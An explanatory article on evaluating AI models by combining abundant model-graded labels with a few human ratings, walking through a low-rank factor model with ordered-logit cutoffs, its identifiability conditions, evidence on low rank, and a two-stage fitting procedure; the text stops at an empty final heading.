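# Combining model-graded labels with scarce human ratings to score AI models

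## Why scarce human ratings are combined with model-graded labels

Many tasks given to AI models, such as writing an essay, replying to a medical question or drawing a picture from a description, have no answer key. Until recently, people judged the outputs. Since about 2023, evaluators have increasingly used another AI model, which receives the prompt, the output and some instructions, and returns a score or a preference. Such a model, together with its instructions and rating scale, is called a grader (some papers say autorater or large language model (LLM) judge). Graders can produce many labels at very little cost, but those labels often differ from human opinion, which is usually what the evaluator wants to measure. Methods that combine the two kinds of label try to estimate human opinion for little more than the cost of grader labels alone.

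### What a few hundred human ratings can settle

Suppose four models each answer the same 1,000 prompts, producing 4,000 outputs. The budget covers 400 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 and practically any number of grader labels. If the evaluator picks the 400 outputs at random, each model gets about 100 human ratings. If each model's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of n ratings has a standard error of 1/√n and a 95% margin of error of about 2/√n.

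| Level of score | Human ratings per model | 95% margin on the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (all 1,000 prompts) | 100 | ±0.2 |
| Category (20 related prompts) | 2 | ±1.4 |
| Prompt-level (one prompt) | 0.1 | usually no estimate at all |

The overall scores can rank models that differ by about 0.3 points, since the margin on the gap between two models is ±0.28. For the category, that margin is ±2 points, half the width of the scale. Single prompts have almost no ratings to average. About 66% of prompts (0.9 to the fourth power) have no ratings for any of the four outputs, and only about 52 of the 1,000 prompts have ratings for two or more models, the minimum for a comparison. Even on those prompts, each rated output has only one person's rating.

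These proportions are realistic. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) used Gecko, which tests four image-generating models on about 1,000 prompts, and BigGen Bench, which tests four language models on 695. When they kept a tenth of the available human ratings, Gecko had fewer than two ratings per prompt and BigGen Bench had fewer than one for every two prompts.

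Buying more ratings is a poor solution when the category is rare. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, the database query language, which accounts for 0.6% of the prompts on a large public voting site. A stable ranking of models on SQL takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. At 0.6%, that requires between 500,000 and 830,000 votes in all, and the paper estimates around a million, which would take months to collect. A narrower category, such as joining SQL tables, would need even more. Yet narrow scores are often the useful ones, because someone choosing a model to write database queries has little use for an average based almost entirely on other kinds of prompts.

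### Two formats for a rating

In a single-output rating, the rater scores one output on its own. In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two models' outputs for the same prompt and says which is better, or calls a tie. People and graders can use either format.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes weaknesses in both pairwise comparisons and single-output ratings by model graders. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models: four models make six pairs, and 100 models make 4,950. Single-output ratings avoid that growth, but they can miss small differences between two outputs, and the scores may drift when the evaluator changes graders. Unlike scores, comparisons also don't show whether both outputs were good or both were bad.

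The best-known collection of human comparisons is Chatbot Arena, the voting site in the SQL example. It had gathered over 240,000 votes when Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains how the voting works. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or neither is good. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted.

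A fairly small number of these votes is enough to establish an overall ordering. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 votes for each pair of models from a set of 4,000 Arena votes, to find the smallest size at which at least 95% of samples had the same winner as the full set. Among 23 pairs with a clear gap (a win rate at least ten points away from even), 25 votes were enough for 15 pairs, 50 for seven and 100 for one. In the four-model case, 400 votes would give each of the six pairs about 67. That would put most clearly different models in the right order but leave most of the 1,000 prompts without a vote.

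### Strengths, abilities and items

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a heap of side-by-side results into one strength per competitor. If s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of models A and B, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' strengths. Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 0.8 gives 69%. Evaluators mostly use the formula in reverse to estimate strengths from votes. If A wins 69 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 67 of 100 against C, the estimated gaps are 0.80 and 0.71. A is then 1.51 above C and should win about 82% of votes against it, even though nobody has compared the two. Arena uses a regression of this type to produce its leaderboard.

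The basic model gives each competitor a single strength regardless of the prompt, so the 69% applies to both SQL queries and limericks.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, also accounts for the prompt. In this theory, the chance that a student answers a question correctly depends on the student's ability and on the question, or "item". The simplest version uses the formula above, with the item's difficulty in place of the opponent's strength. A student of ability 1 has an 88% chance on an item of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. In AI evaluation, the student is a model and the item is a prompt.

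This simplest version still puts the models in the same order on every prompt, because a hard prompt lowers every model's chances together. Richer versions give each model several abilities and each prompt a separate demand for each ability. A model that is good at arithmetic and bad at rhyme can then lead on one prompt and trail on the next, so there is no longer a unique overall ranking, as Maia Polo and colleagues point out. But with ten abilities and 1,000 prompts, there are 10,000 demands to estimate, too many for 400 human ratings to determine.

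### Large tables from a few hidden factors

Film ratings show why such a problem can be solved. A table of 1,000 viewers and 500 films has 500,000 cells, and a cell is filled in only if the viewer has watched and rated the film. But each viewer's ratings are related because they reflect the same tastes. Suppose a liking for action and a liking for romance account for most of those tastes. Each viewer then gets two numbers for these likings, and each film gets two numbers for how much action and romance it contains. These 3,000 numbers are enough to predict a rating for every cell, by multiplying the viewer's and film's numbers for action, doing the same for romance, and adding the results. For example, a viewer with 2 for action and −1 for romance should rate a film with 1 for action and 0.5 for romance 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 points above average.

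Mathematicians call a table like this low-rank, where the rank is the number of hidden factors. Nobody has to specify factors such as "action" or "romance" in advance. A fitting procedure searches for the numbers that best reproduce the filled cells, and the factors it finds may have no obvious name.

Now let a new viewer join. If earlier viewers' ratings have already fixed the films' numbers, the newcomer has only two unknowns, and a handful of ratings will pin them down well enough to predict the other several hundred. Maia Polo and colleagues put human raters in the newcomer's position. The graders are the earlier viewers, and the outputs are the films. Thousands of grader labels fix the numbers that describe models and prompts, and the few human ratings have to settle only how much people respond to each factor. (The full model has a third dimension, for raters, and rules for turning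 quantities into rating categories.)

The low-rank assumption is that a short list of factors can capture human opinion across prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues list it first among the assumptions that may fail. It would fail if people's reactions to each prompt depended on something specific to that prompt.

### Bias and noise

A grader's errors can include noise, which makes scores too high on some outputs and too low on others, and bias, which shifts scores in a consistent direction. Averaging more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. If a grader scores one model's outputs half a point too high on average, with a scatter of 1 point around that, the average of 100 labels will be 0.5 too high, give or take 0.2. The average of 10,000 labels will still be 0.5 too high, give or take 0.02.

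Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured both parts. They had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test with scores from 1 to 10, and used the same five models as graders. If one grader drawn at random from the five scores one output per question, the variance of a model's average score over n questions is

(question variance + output variance + residual variance) / n + grader variance.

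For the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, the three variances in the bracket add up to 3.28, and dividing by 80 questions gives 0.04. The grader variance is 0.95 and does not depend on n. Using 8,000 questions would reduce the 0.04 to 0.0004 but leave the grader variance at 0.95.

In Zhu and colleagues' study, the ranking of models depended on the grader. With Qwen as the grader, Qwen scored 8.02 and tied for first place with Gemini 3 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, Qwen scored 5.99 and came last, 2.7 points behind Gemini. An offset that a grader applied equally to every model would not have changed the ranking. Averaging over several graders cancels some of this bias, but not an error that all the graders share. Zhu and colleagues use the average of the five graders as their reference, so a shared error would not show up in their figures.

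A grader can also be biased on a particular output, making the same mistake every time it grades that output. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for juries built by asking a single Qwen3 model repeatedly. By the usual formula for averaging correlated votes, such a jury is worth at most about 1.06 independent votes, however many votes it includes.

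Han and Kim found something similar when they ran five newer graders three times each on the same 500 comparisons. Depending on the grader, all three verdicts matched in 81% to 100% of cases, but agreement with the human vote was weak. The median kappa was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Little of that disagreement can be noise in the graders, but some of it is noise in the human votes, because each comparison had only one visitor's vote.

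In the same experiment, for two of the five graders, 25 verdicts were enough to reproduce the human winner on 22 of the 23 clear pairs, while eight of those pairs required 50 or more human votes. Where a grader's bias is small, its labels are less noisy than individual people's votes, but finding out where the bias is small requires human ratings.

### Three uses for grader labels

The oldest use of model-graded labels is substitution, where the grader's average score replaces the human average. Zheng and colleagues supported this in 2023 when they found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes the routine that has developed since, in which evaluators collect some expert ratings, check that the grader's agreement with them passes a threshold,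 and then discard the expert ratings and rely on the grader alone. Kim objects that average agreement can hide large differences between kinds of item, and cites work on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and graders ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Han and Kim's results are also evidence against substitution. The rank correlation between a grader's ordering of nine models and the human ordering was 0.89 for the two best graders and 0.17 for the worst, and an evaluator would have needed human votes to tell the good graders from the bad.

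A more careful evaluator uses human ratings to correct the grader's score. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a grader that marks 30% of incorrect answers as correct and 10% of correct answers as incorrect. If half of a model's answers are correct, the grader will mark 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% as correct. If 90% are correct, it will mark 84% as correct. A larger test set would not correct either figure. But an evaluator can estimate the grader's error rates from answers that both people and the grader have marked, then solve the same equation for the true accuracy and recover 50% and 90%. Prediction-powered inference, a widely used family of methods, corrects averages more generally. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) uses a small number of human annotations to improve the grader's individual judgments.

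Using human ratings to correct a grader's labels has limits. In *The RAT* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering systems that look up documents, the grader passed so many bad answers that even a large number of its labels could not replace a modest number of human ones. An average correction estimated over many prompts also does not show which prompts the grader got wrong.

Maia Polo and colleagues use the grader's labels to learn representations, which are lists of numbers that place each model and each prompt on hidden factors, rather than treating each label as an estimate of the human rating. They then use the human ratings to determine how much people value each factor. A grader can therefore be useful even if it is a bad substitute for a person. For example, if a grader always scores long answers too highly, its labels still carry information about which models write at length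 on which prompts, and the human ratings can then give length a small or negative weight. However, a few hundred human ratings cannot easily add a factor that matters to people but isn't reflected in any grader's labels.

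## A statistical model with a few hidden factors

In March 2026, Maia Polo and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and Google DeepMind, proposed a statistical model in which grader labels and human ratings depend on the same few hidden factors. The model gives each output a capability score for each rater, then converts that score into a probability for each possible rating.

### Three lists of numbers

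The labels form a three-way table of models by prompts by raters. Each cell holds the label that one rater gave to one model's output on one prompt. All the people who supplied ratings count together as rater 0, and the graders are raters 1, 2, 3 and so on. Most of the human cells are empty.

The capability score of model i on prompt j for rater k is

score(i, j, k) = θ(i,1) a(j,1) γ(k,1) + θ(i,2) a(j,2) γ(k,2) + … + θ(i,R) a(j,R) γ(k,R).

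R is the number of hidden factors, which Maia Polo and colleagues set to 10 in all their experiments. For each factor r, θ(i,r) is the model's ability on that factor, a(j,r) is how much the prompt requires it, and γ(k,r) is how much weight the rater gives it. These three numbers are multiplied together, so a factor contributes nothing if any of them is zero. For example, skill at rhyme doesn't matter on a prompt about tax law, or to a rater who gives rhyme no weight. The numbers can also be negative, so one rater can mark outputs down for something that another rewards. Mathematicians call this kind of sum a CP decomposition, which dates from 1970 work by Carroll and Chang and by Harshman.

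Here is an example with two factors.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's abilities | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Model B's abilities | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Prompt's demands | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Human weights | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Grader's weights | 0.3 | 1.2 |

For the human rater, model A scores 1.0 × 1.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.56, and model B scores 0.4 × 1.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.90. The same calculation with the grader's weights gives 0.57 for A and 0.78 for B. If each rater has to pick a winner, with probabilities that depend on the score difference as in the Bradley–Terry model, the human rater prefers A about 66% of the time and the grader about 45%.

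People and the grader disagree about which model is better, even though the models and the prompt have the same representations for both. Multiplying abilities by demands shows that A is ahead by 0.9 on factor 1 and behind by 0.4 on factor 2. People give factor 1 a weight of 1.0 and factor 2 a weight of 0.6, so for them A's overall lead is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.66. The grader's weights are 0.3 and 1.2, which puts A behind, at 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 1.2 = −0.21. An evaluator who knew the 0.9 and the −0.4 from grader labels would need human ratings only to estimate the two human weights.

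The order can also change with the prompt. If the demands were 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1.5 and 0.5, the human scores would be 0.68 for A and 1.10 for B, and people would choose A 40% of the time.

BigGen Bench has four models, 695 prompts and, in Maia Polo and colleagues' version, 15 graders plus the human rater, which makes 4 × 695 × 16 = 44,480 capability scores. With ten factors, the three lists reduce these to 10 × (4 + 695 + 16) = 7,150 numbers, only ten of which describe the human rater.

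### From a capability score to a rating

Raters don't report capability scores. They choose from a few ordered categories, such as 1 to 5, and they use those categories differently. The factor model therefore gives each rater a set of cutoffs, one fewer than the number of categories. With σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), categories numbered from 0 to C − 1, and cutoffs β(1) < β(2) < … < β(C−1), the chances are

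- lowest category: σ(β(1) − score)
- category y, in between: σ(β(y+1) − score) − σ(β(y) − score)
- highest category: 1 − σ(β(C−1) − score).

Statisticians call this an ordered logit. A higher score moves probability from the lower categories to the higher ones. Suppose the human cutoffs on a scale from 1 to 5 are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The scores of 1.56 and 0.90 from the example then give these chances:

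| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (1.56) | 7% | 10% | 19% | 24% | 39% | 3.8 |
| Model B (0.90) | 13% | 16% | 24% | 23% | 25% | 3.3 |

A stricter rater with the same weights would have higher cutoffs. With cutoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, model A's average falls from 3.8 to 3.0, although its capability score is still 1.56. Because the cutoffs account for differences in strictness and in the number of categories, one table can hold ratings from graders with quite different scales. For Gecko and the Arena data, half of the graders fill in a checklist for each output, and Maia Polo and colleagues sort the share of passed items into ten categories. The other half compare two outputs.

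For a side-by-side comparison, the formulas use the difference between the two models' scores in place of a single score, and the categories run from a win for the first model to a win for the second. If B comes first and A second, the difference between their human scores is 0.66. With cutoffs at −0.5 and 0.5, B has a 24% chance of winning, A has a 54% chance, and the chance of a tie is 22%. Moving the cutoffs further apart makes ties more common.

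The cutoffs can also account for a preference for whichever output comes second. Suppose a grader that can't declare ties picks A 70% of the time when A is second, and B 50% of the time when B is second. The log-odds of choosing the second output are 0.85 and 0. Half the difference between them, 0.42, is A's real lead over B. The cutoff is minus their average, or −0.42. With that cutoff, the grader would choose the second of two equally good outputs about 60% of the time.

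Maia Polo and colleagues list the ordered logit among the assumptions that may fail. The model treats people as a single rater with the same cutoffs on every prompt, so two outputs with the same average human rating must also have the same spread of ratings. If everyone gives one joke a 3, but another divides people with opposite tastes so that half give it a 1 and half give it a 5, no pair of capability scores can reproduce both patterns.

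### Two older models as special cases

With one rater, two categories and all prompts treated as a single prompt, the sum over factors reduces to one number per model, s. The chance that A beats B is then σ(s(A) − s(B) − β(1)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula when the cutoff β(1) is zero.

With one rater and single-output ratings, the statistical model is a version of the graded response model from item response theory. Educational testers use that model for questions marked in steps, such as 0 to 4 points, instead of right or wrong. Usually each question has its own cutoffs, so a hard question can require more ability for every mark. In Maia Polo and colleagues' version, the cutoffs belong to the rater, so the factors have to account for a prompt's difficulty. A factor on which all the models have equal ability can do this, because a prompt that requires it raises or lowers every model's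 score by the same amount.

Both older models have only one rater, so neither has any way to use a grader's labels without treating them as human ratings.

### What the labels can determine

Even unlimited labels would not determine every number in the factor model, because different sets of numbers can give every label the same probability. Some of these ambiguities are harmless. For single-output ratings, adding 1 to all of a rater's capability scores and cutoffs leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Maia Polo and colleagues' proof sets the first cutoff to zero. Doubling every model's ability on factor 1 and halving every rater's weight on it also leaves them unchanged, as does swapping the names "factor 1" and "factor 2". The proof removes these ambiguities by fixing the length and sign of each list and ordering the factors by size.

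A more serious ambiguity can arise when there is only one grader. Even if its scores for the models on all the prompts fit two factors perfectly, there are infinitely many ways to split those scores into two factors, just as there are infinitely many ways to draw a pair of axes on a map. All of these splits describe the grader's scores equally well. But the human scores have to be a weighted sum of the same two factors, and those factors differ from split to split. Two evaluators with identical grader labels could therefore predict different human preferences.

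Several graders with different tastes can remove this ambiguity, since a split that suits one of them will usually not suit the others. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal from 1977 gives a condition that is enough to guarantee a unique split. The Kruskal rank of a list is the largest number n such that any n of its columns (one column per factor) are linearly independent, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The split is unique, apart from the harmless changes above, if

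Kruskal rank of models + Kruskal rank of prompts + Kruskal rank of raters ≥ 2R + 2.

In the two-factor example, the right-hand side is 6 and each list can contribute at most 2, so all three must contribute 2. The models do, because A and B have different profiles. The raters do too, and the prompts would if we added a second one with a different mix of demands. If every rater weighted the factors in the same proportions, the raters would contribute only 1 and the condition could not hold, however many raters there were.

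With ten factors, the sum has to reach 22. In BigGen Bench, the four models can contribute at most 4, while the prompts and the 15 graders can contribute up to 10 each, for a maximum of 24. Gecko has four models and eight graders, so its maximum is 4 + 10 + 8 = 22, exactly the required sum. The split could still be unique if the sum fell short, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the condition is a reason to want more models and more varied graders when R is large.

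Maia Polo and colleagues don't impose their full set of constraints when they fit the factor model, because they want accurate capability scores and don't need to interpret individual factors. This is reasonable for the harmless ambiguities. If the fitting procedure doubles the abilities on a factor, the weight fitted to the human ratings will be half as large, and the predictions will be identical. A factor also doesn't need a name to predict well. But their argument doesn't apply to the ambiguity in how the grader scores split into factors, which can change the predictions.

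### Comparing scores across prompts

Side-by-side comparisons alone also can't determine the overall level of the models' scores on a prompt. Votes depend only on the difference between two models' scores, so adding 5 to every model's score on one prompt leaves all the votes on that prompt as likely as before. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) shows the same for Arena votes grouped by category, and sets the level by convention, requiring the models' scores in each category to add up to zero.

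Under that convention, the two human scores in the example become 0.33 for A and −0.33 for B. On the prompt with demands of 0.5 and 1.5, they become −0.21 for A and 0.21 for B. Both models may have answered this second prompt very well, with B slightly better, so A's lower score there doesn't show that its answer was worse than its answer to the first. The evaluator can compare gaps across prompts (A leads by 0.66 on one and trails by 0.42 on the other) but not the scores themselves.

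Single-output ratings fill this gap only if they come from people. Ratings from graders may reveal a factor that raises every model's grade on easy prompts, but that factor cancels out of every comparison, so human votes don't show how much weight people would give it. With single-output ratings from people, the human cutoffs are the same on every prompt, so a score of 1.56 always implies the same chances of a 1, a 2 and so on.

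### Is human opinion low-rank?

Everything so far assumes that a short list of factors is enough. How much this restricts the scores depends on the shape of the table. BigGen Bench and Gecko have four models each, and a table with four rows has rank at most 4, whatever ratings it contains. The Arena data has ten models, so its table has rank at most 10. Ten factors therefore place no limit on how one rater's scores can vary across models and prompts in any of these datasets.

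The factor model limits how raters can differ from each other. With four models and 16 raters, an arbitrary three-way table can require up to 4 × 16 = 64 factors, but the factor model allows only ten. Each factor is in effect a table of models by prompts that all raters share, and the human table must be a weighted sum of these ten. The low-rank assumption is therefore that people's preferences are a mixture of patterns already present in the graders' labels.

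The best-documented evidence of low rank comes from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and tool use. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table. To find the table's rank, they hid some of the known scores, predicted them using different numbers of factors, and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. The error was lowest with two factors and rose with more. A prediction method built on this result had a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores.

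The first factor is general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, and it ranks the models in nearly the same order as their average scores do (rank correlation of 0.89). The second separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition mathematics and web search by AI agents. Earlier studies that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite also found few factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 27 tasks, and Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 12 benchmarks and 591 models.

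As a second check, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took smaller tables with no missing scores and measured the share of the variation among models that one or two factors could explain.

| Benchmarks | Models | One factor | Two factors | Most factors possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 4 |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 6 |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 5 |

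The last column follows from the size of each table after the benchmark averages are subtracted. Two factors out of a possible four or five would explain much of almost any table, so this check is weaker than the one with hidden scores.

Even if benchmark scores have rank 2, human preferences on single prompts may not. A benchmark score averages over many prompts, which removes most of what is peculiar to each one. Suppose that half the variance in models' scores on a single prompt comes from shared factors and half from quirks of that prompt. In an average over 400 prompts, the variance from quirks shrinks to 1/400 of its original size, and the shared factors account for 99.75% of the remaining variance. The table of averages would look almost perfectly low-rank, but a prediction based on the shared factors would miss half the variance on a single prompt.

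The 84 models also range from Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough for a phone, to GPT-5.5, and differences that large are bound to produce a strong general factor. Someone choosing between four good models would see a much weaker one. Most of the 133 benchmarks test performance on tasks, and very few record human preferences. The table also has no dimension for raters, and the factor model of Maia Polo and colleagues places its restriction on that dimension.

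*Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) used human votes from Arena on thirty models in ten categories to compare a low-rank table of models by categories with a separate Bradley–Terry model for each category. The low-rank version was better at finding the top models when votes in a category were scarce, so human preferences in one category help predict those in another. But each category is an average over many prompts, and all the votes come from people, so the result is not evidence about whether model graders respond to the same factors.

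In *MultiwayPAM*, Watanabe and Sun (2026) studied tables that do include single prompts and a dimension for raters, though none of the raters were human. For each of two sets of 50 questions, they had GPT-4o mini answer in the character of 50 different people, such as a nurse and a software engineer, and then grade every answer from 1 to 4 in the character of 50 people. This produced 125,000 scores per set. Their method sorts the questions, the answerers and the graders into five clusters each and picks a typical member to represent each cluster. It then keeps swapping representatives for other members as long as the swaps reduce the error. A table of clusters is a simple kind of low-rank table in which all members of a cluster share the same numbers.

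The representatives' 125 scores reproduced the full tables with typical (root-mean-square) errors of 0.70 and 0.53 points, compared with 0.82 and 0.57 for an older clustering method. When Watanabe and Sun used the average of each block of scores instead of its representative, the two methods were about equally accurate. Errors of this size are large on a scale that spans only three points, so five clusters in each direction leave out a lot of detail.

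For one set of questions, 37 of the 50 grading characters fell into a single cluster. For the other set, the scores depended mainly on the question. Giving one AI model many characters apparently didn't produce many different scoring patterns. That would make a grader table easy to compress but leave few patterns from which to model human preferences. Watanabe and Sun had no human ratings to test this. The same problem could affect the Gecko and Arena experiments of Maia Polo and colleagues, whose graders are all one AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with different instructions.

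### Choosing the number of factors

The factor model cannot represent what people care about if it has too few factors, and it starts to overfit if it has too many, meaning that it fits accidents in the labels that would not recur in new ones. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend setting aside some human ratings and choosing the number of factors, R, that predicts them best.

They examined how R affects both stages of fitting, first to grader labels and then to human ratings. They measured the loss, which is lower when the factor model gives higher probability to the labels that raters chose. As R increased, the first-stage loss fell, with overfitting at larger values. The second-stage loss fell with it only up to a point. Beyond that, fitting the grader labels more closely no longer improved predictions of human ratings, so an evaluator can't choose R from grader labels alone.

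Maia Polo and colleagues chose ten factors because that number gave reasonable results on all three datasets. They report their main results on the same datasets, which gave the choice a slight advantage that an evaluator with new data would not have, although using one value for all three limits how much chance could have helped. A bigger problem is that the test of R used 80% of the human ratings for training. On BigGen Bench that is 2,224 ratings, which is ample for estimating ten weights and four cutoffs. A tenth of all the human ratings would be 278, and an evaluator with only 50 would have fewer than four for each of the 14 unknowns. With so few ratings, a model with fewer factors might well predict better. It would also give narrower margins of error, as Maia Polo and colleagues note, because it would have fewer human weights to estimate. But those margins are calculated on the assumption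 that the factors are sufficient, so they would not widen to reflect any preference that the smaller model left out.

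## Learning from grader labels, then calibrating to human ratings

For a benchmark like Gecko, the factor model has more than 10,000 parameters, but only about a dozen describe the human raters. Maia Polo and colleagues first fit the other parameters to grader labels, then fit these few to human ratings.

### Collecting the grader labels

Earlier work had already produced enough grader labels for BigGen Bench, so no new ones were needed. The benchmark's creators supplied five sets of ratings. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* supplied ten more from seven AI models, three of which graded under two different sets of instructions. The resulting 15 graders range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1.

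For Gecko and the Arena data, all the graders are Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Maia Polo and colleagues made the graders differ by varying the rating format and the persona, a short description of who the grader is and what it values. The Arena data has 24 graders, made from 12 personas in both formats. The "Pragmatic Professional" penalises padding, the "Deep-Dive Researcher" rewards thoroughness, the "Beginner" objects to unexplained jargon, and the "AI Ethicist" prefers a safe refusal to a harmful answer. A long technical answer should therefore please the researcher and put off the beginner, and such disagreements help the fitting procedure separate the hidden factors. Gecko has eight graders, four for comparisons and four for single outputs. One only counts objects and checks their positions, and another looks for glitches, anatomical errors and impossible lighting.

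In a side-by-side comparison, the grader first writes an explanation, then picks a winner or a tie, and finally rates any winner as slightly, moderately or significantly better. These answers can form seven ordered categories, from a significant win for the first output to a significant win for the second.

The grader rates single outputs in two steps. It first writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions based on the prompt, then answers the same questions for each model's output so that the results are comparable. One sample prompt is for an oil painting in the style of Rembrandt, with two fluffy ginger cats playing chess on a round wooden table and a note reading "Checkmate!". Its checklist has eight questions, such as whether the medium is an oil painting and whether the table is round. An image that passes six of them has a share of 75%, which falls in the eighth of the ten rating categories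 if they are equally wide.

A checklist can count merits, so that a higher share of yes answers is better, or faults, so that a higher share is worse. The factor model can handle either, since a grader's weights can be negative. But each grader has to keep to one direction on all its checklists, or its scores will mean opposite things on different prompts. The sample checklist for one Arena persona, the "Creative Ideator", seems to break this rule. For a prompt asking for a new superhero, five of its seven questions are about merits, such as a novel power, and two are about faults: whether the concept is a cliché and whether it merely combines two famous heroes. An idea with every merit and no faults gets five yes answers. If it also merely combined two famous heroes, it would get six and score higher.

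Maia Polo and colleagues sampled eight labels for every input, at a setting that lets the grader's answers vary, and used all eight in the fit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that graders' ratings can change from one sample to the next and tend to cover only a small part of the scale, which helps explain why repeats are useful. Suppose a grader gives almost everything a 4, but would give one output a 5 in 10% of samples and another a 5 in 40%. A single label for each will probably not separate them, but eight labels would contain about one 5 for the first output and three for the second. Repeats reduce a grader's noise but not its bias. *Reference-Free Rating* also finds that ratings taken from a grader's internal probabilities or activations work at least as well as the scores it writes out.

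If each Gecko grader labels every output or every pair, the four single-output graders produce 4 × 4,000 × 8 = 128,000 labels and the four comparison graders produce 4 × 6,000 × 8 = 192,000. Gecko has about 18,000 human comparisons in total.

### Stage 1: fitting the representations

The first stage uses maximum likelihood, which means looking for the numbers that make the observed grader labels most probable. Each label has a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the factor model gives it. If the current numbers give a label a 20% chance, its loss is 1.61. If a change in the numbers raises the chance to 40%, the loss falls to 0.92. The procedure tries to minimise the total over all grader labels:

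1. Choose random starting values for the models' abilities, the prompts' demands, and the graders' weights and cutoffs.
2. Take a small batch of labels and work out how a small change in each number would affect the loss.
3. Move all the numbers a little way in the directions that reduce the loss. The rule for the size of each move is Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm for neural networks.
4. Restore two constraints, on the cutoffs and on the scale of the factors.
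5. Repeat with further batches, going through the whole set of labels many times.

The first constraint keeps each grader's cutoffs in order. If two cutoffs crossed, the category between them would have a negative probability. The procedure therefore stores the lowest cutoff and the gaps between successive cutoffs. For example, a lowest cutoff of −1 and three gaps of 1 give cutoffs of −1, 0, 1 and 2. If a gap falls below a set nonnegative minimum, step 4 resets it to that minimum.

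The second constraint fixes the scale. For each factor, step 4 rescales the models' abilities so that their squares add up to 1, and does the same for the prompts' demands. In the two-factor example, abilities of 1.0 and 0.4 on factor 1 become 0.93 and 0.37, and the rater weights can grow to compensate. Maia Polo and colleagues say this normalisation reduces flexibility, but they found that it gave better results.

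Because abilities, demands and weights are multiplied together, the search can stop at a local minimum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different set of values would. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore run it from several random starts with several step sizes, and keep the run with the lowest loss on the grader labels. This choice doesn't use human ratings, so the chosen run may not have the split into factors that best fits human opinion. An evaluator with enough human ratings could carry several runs into the second stage and compare them on held-out ratings.

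### Stage 2: fitting the human weights

The second stage holds everything learned in the first stage fixed. For each output that a person has rated, the evaluator multiplies the model's abilities by the prompt's demands, factor by factor, to get ten numbers. This leaves only the ten human weights and the human cutoffs to estimate. When a person has compared two outputs, the evaluator subtracts one output's ten numbers from the other's and uses the differences instead.

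This is an ordinal regression that standard statistics packages can fit, with ten input columns and a human rating as the outcome. Unlike stage 1, it usually has a single best solution, because the model doesn't multiply unknowns together. Maia Polo and colleagues find that solution with BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that works well when there are few unknowns.

Freezing the representations greatly reduces what the human ratings have to settle.

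| Fitted to human ratings | Unknown numbers |
|---|---|
| Stage 2, with preferences as win, tie or loss | 10 weights + 2 cutoffs = 12 |
| Stage 2, with ratings from 1 to 5 | 10 weights + 4 cutoffs = 14 |
| Four models and 1,000 prompts from human ratings alone, from 1 to 5 | 40 abilities + 10,000 demands + 4 cutoffs = 10,044 |

With 400 human ratings, stage 2 has about 29 ratings for each unknown. The version without graders has about 25 unknowns for each rating.

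*CORDIAL* (2026) uses an even simpler calibration. It treats a grader's score as a noisy sensor reading and uses a few labels to correct its offset, gain and concentration. This takes five parameters in all, fewer than half as many as stage 2. But correcting the final score can't change how much each factor counts towards it. If a grader gives the same score to a long, careless answer and a short, careful one, correcting that score alone won't separate them.

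### How votes on one prompt change another

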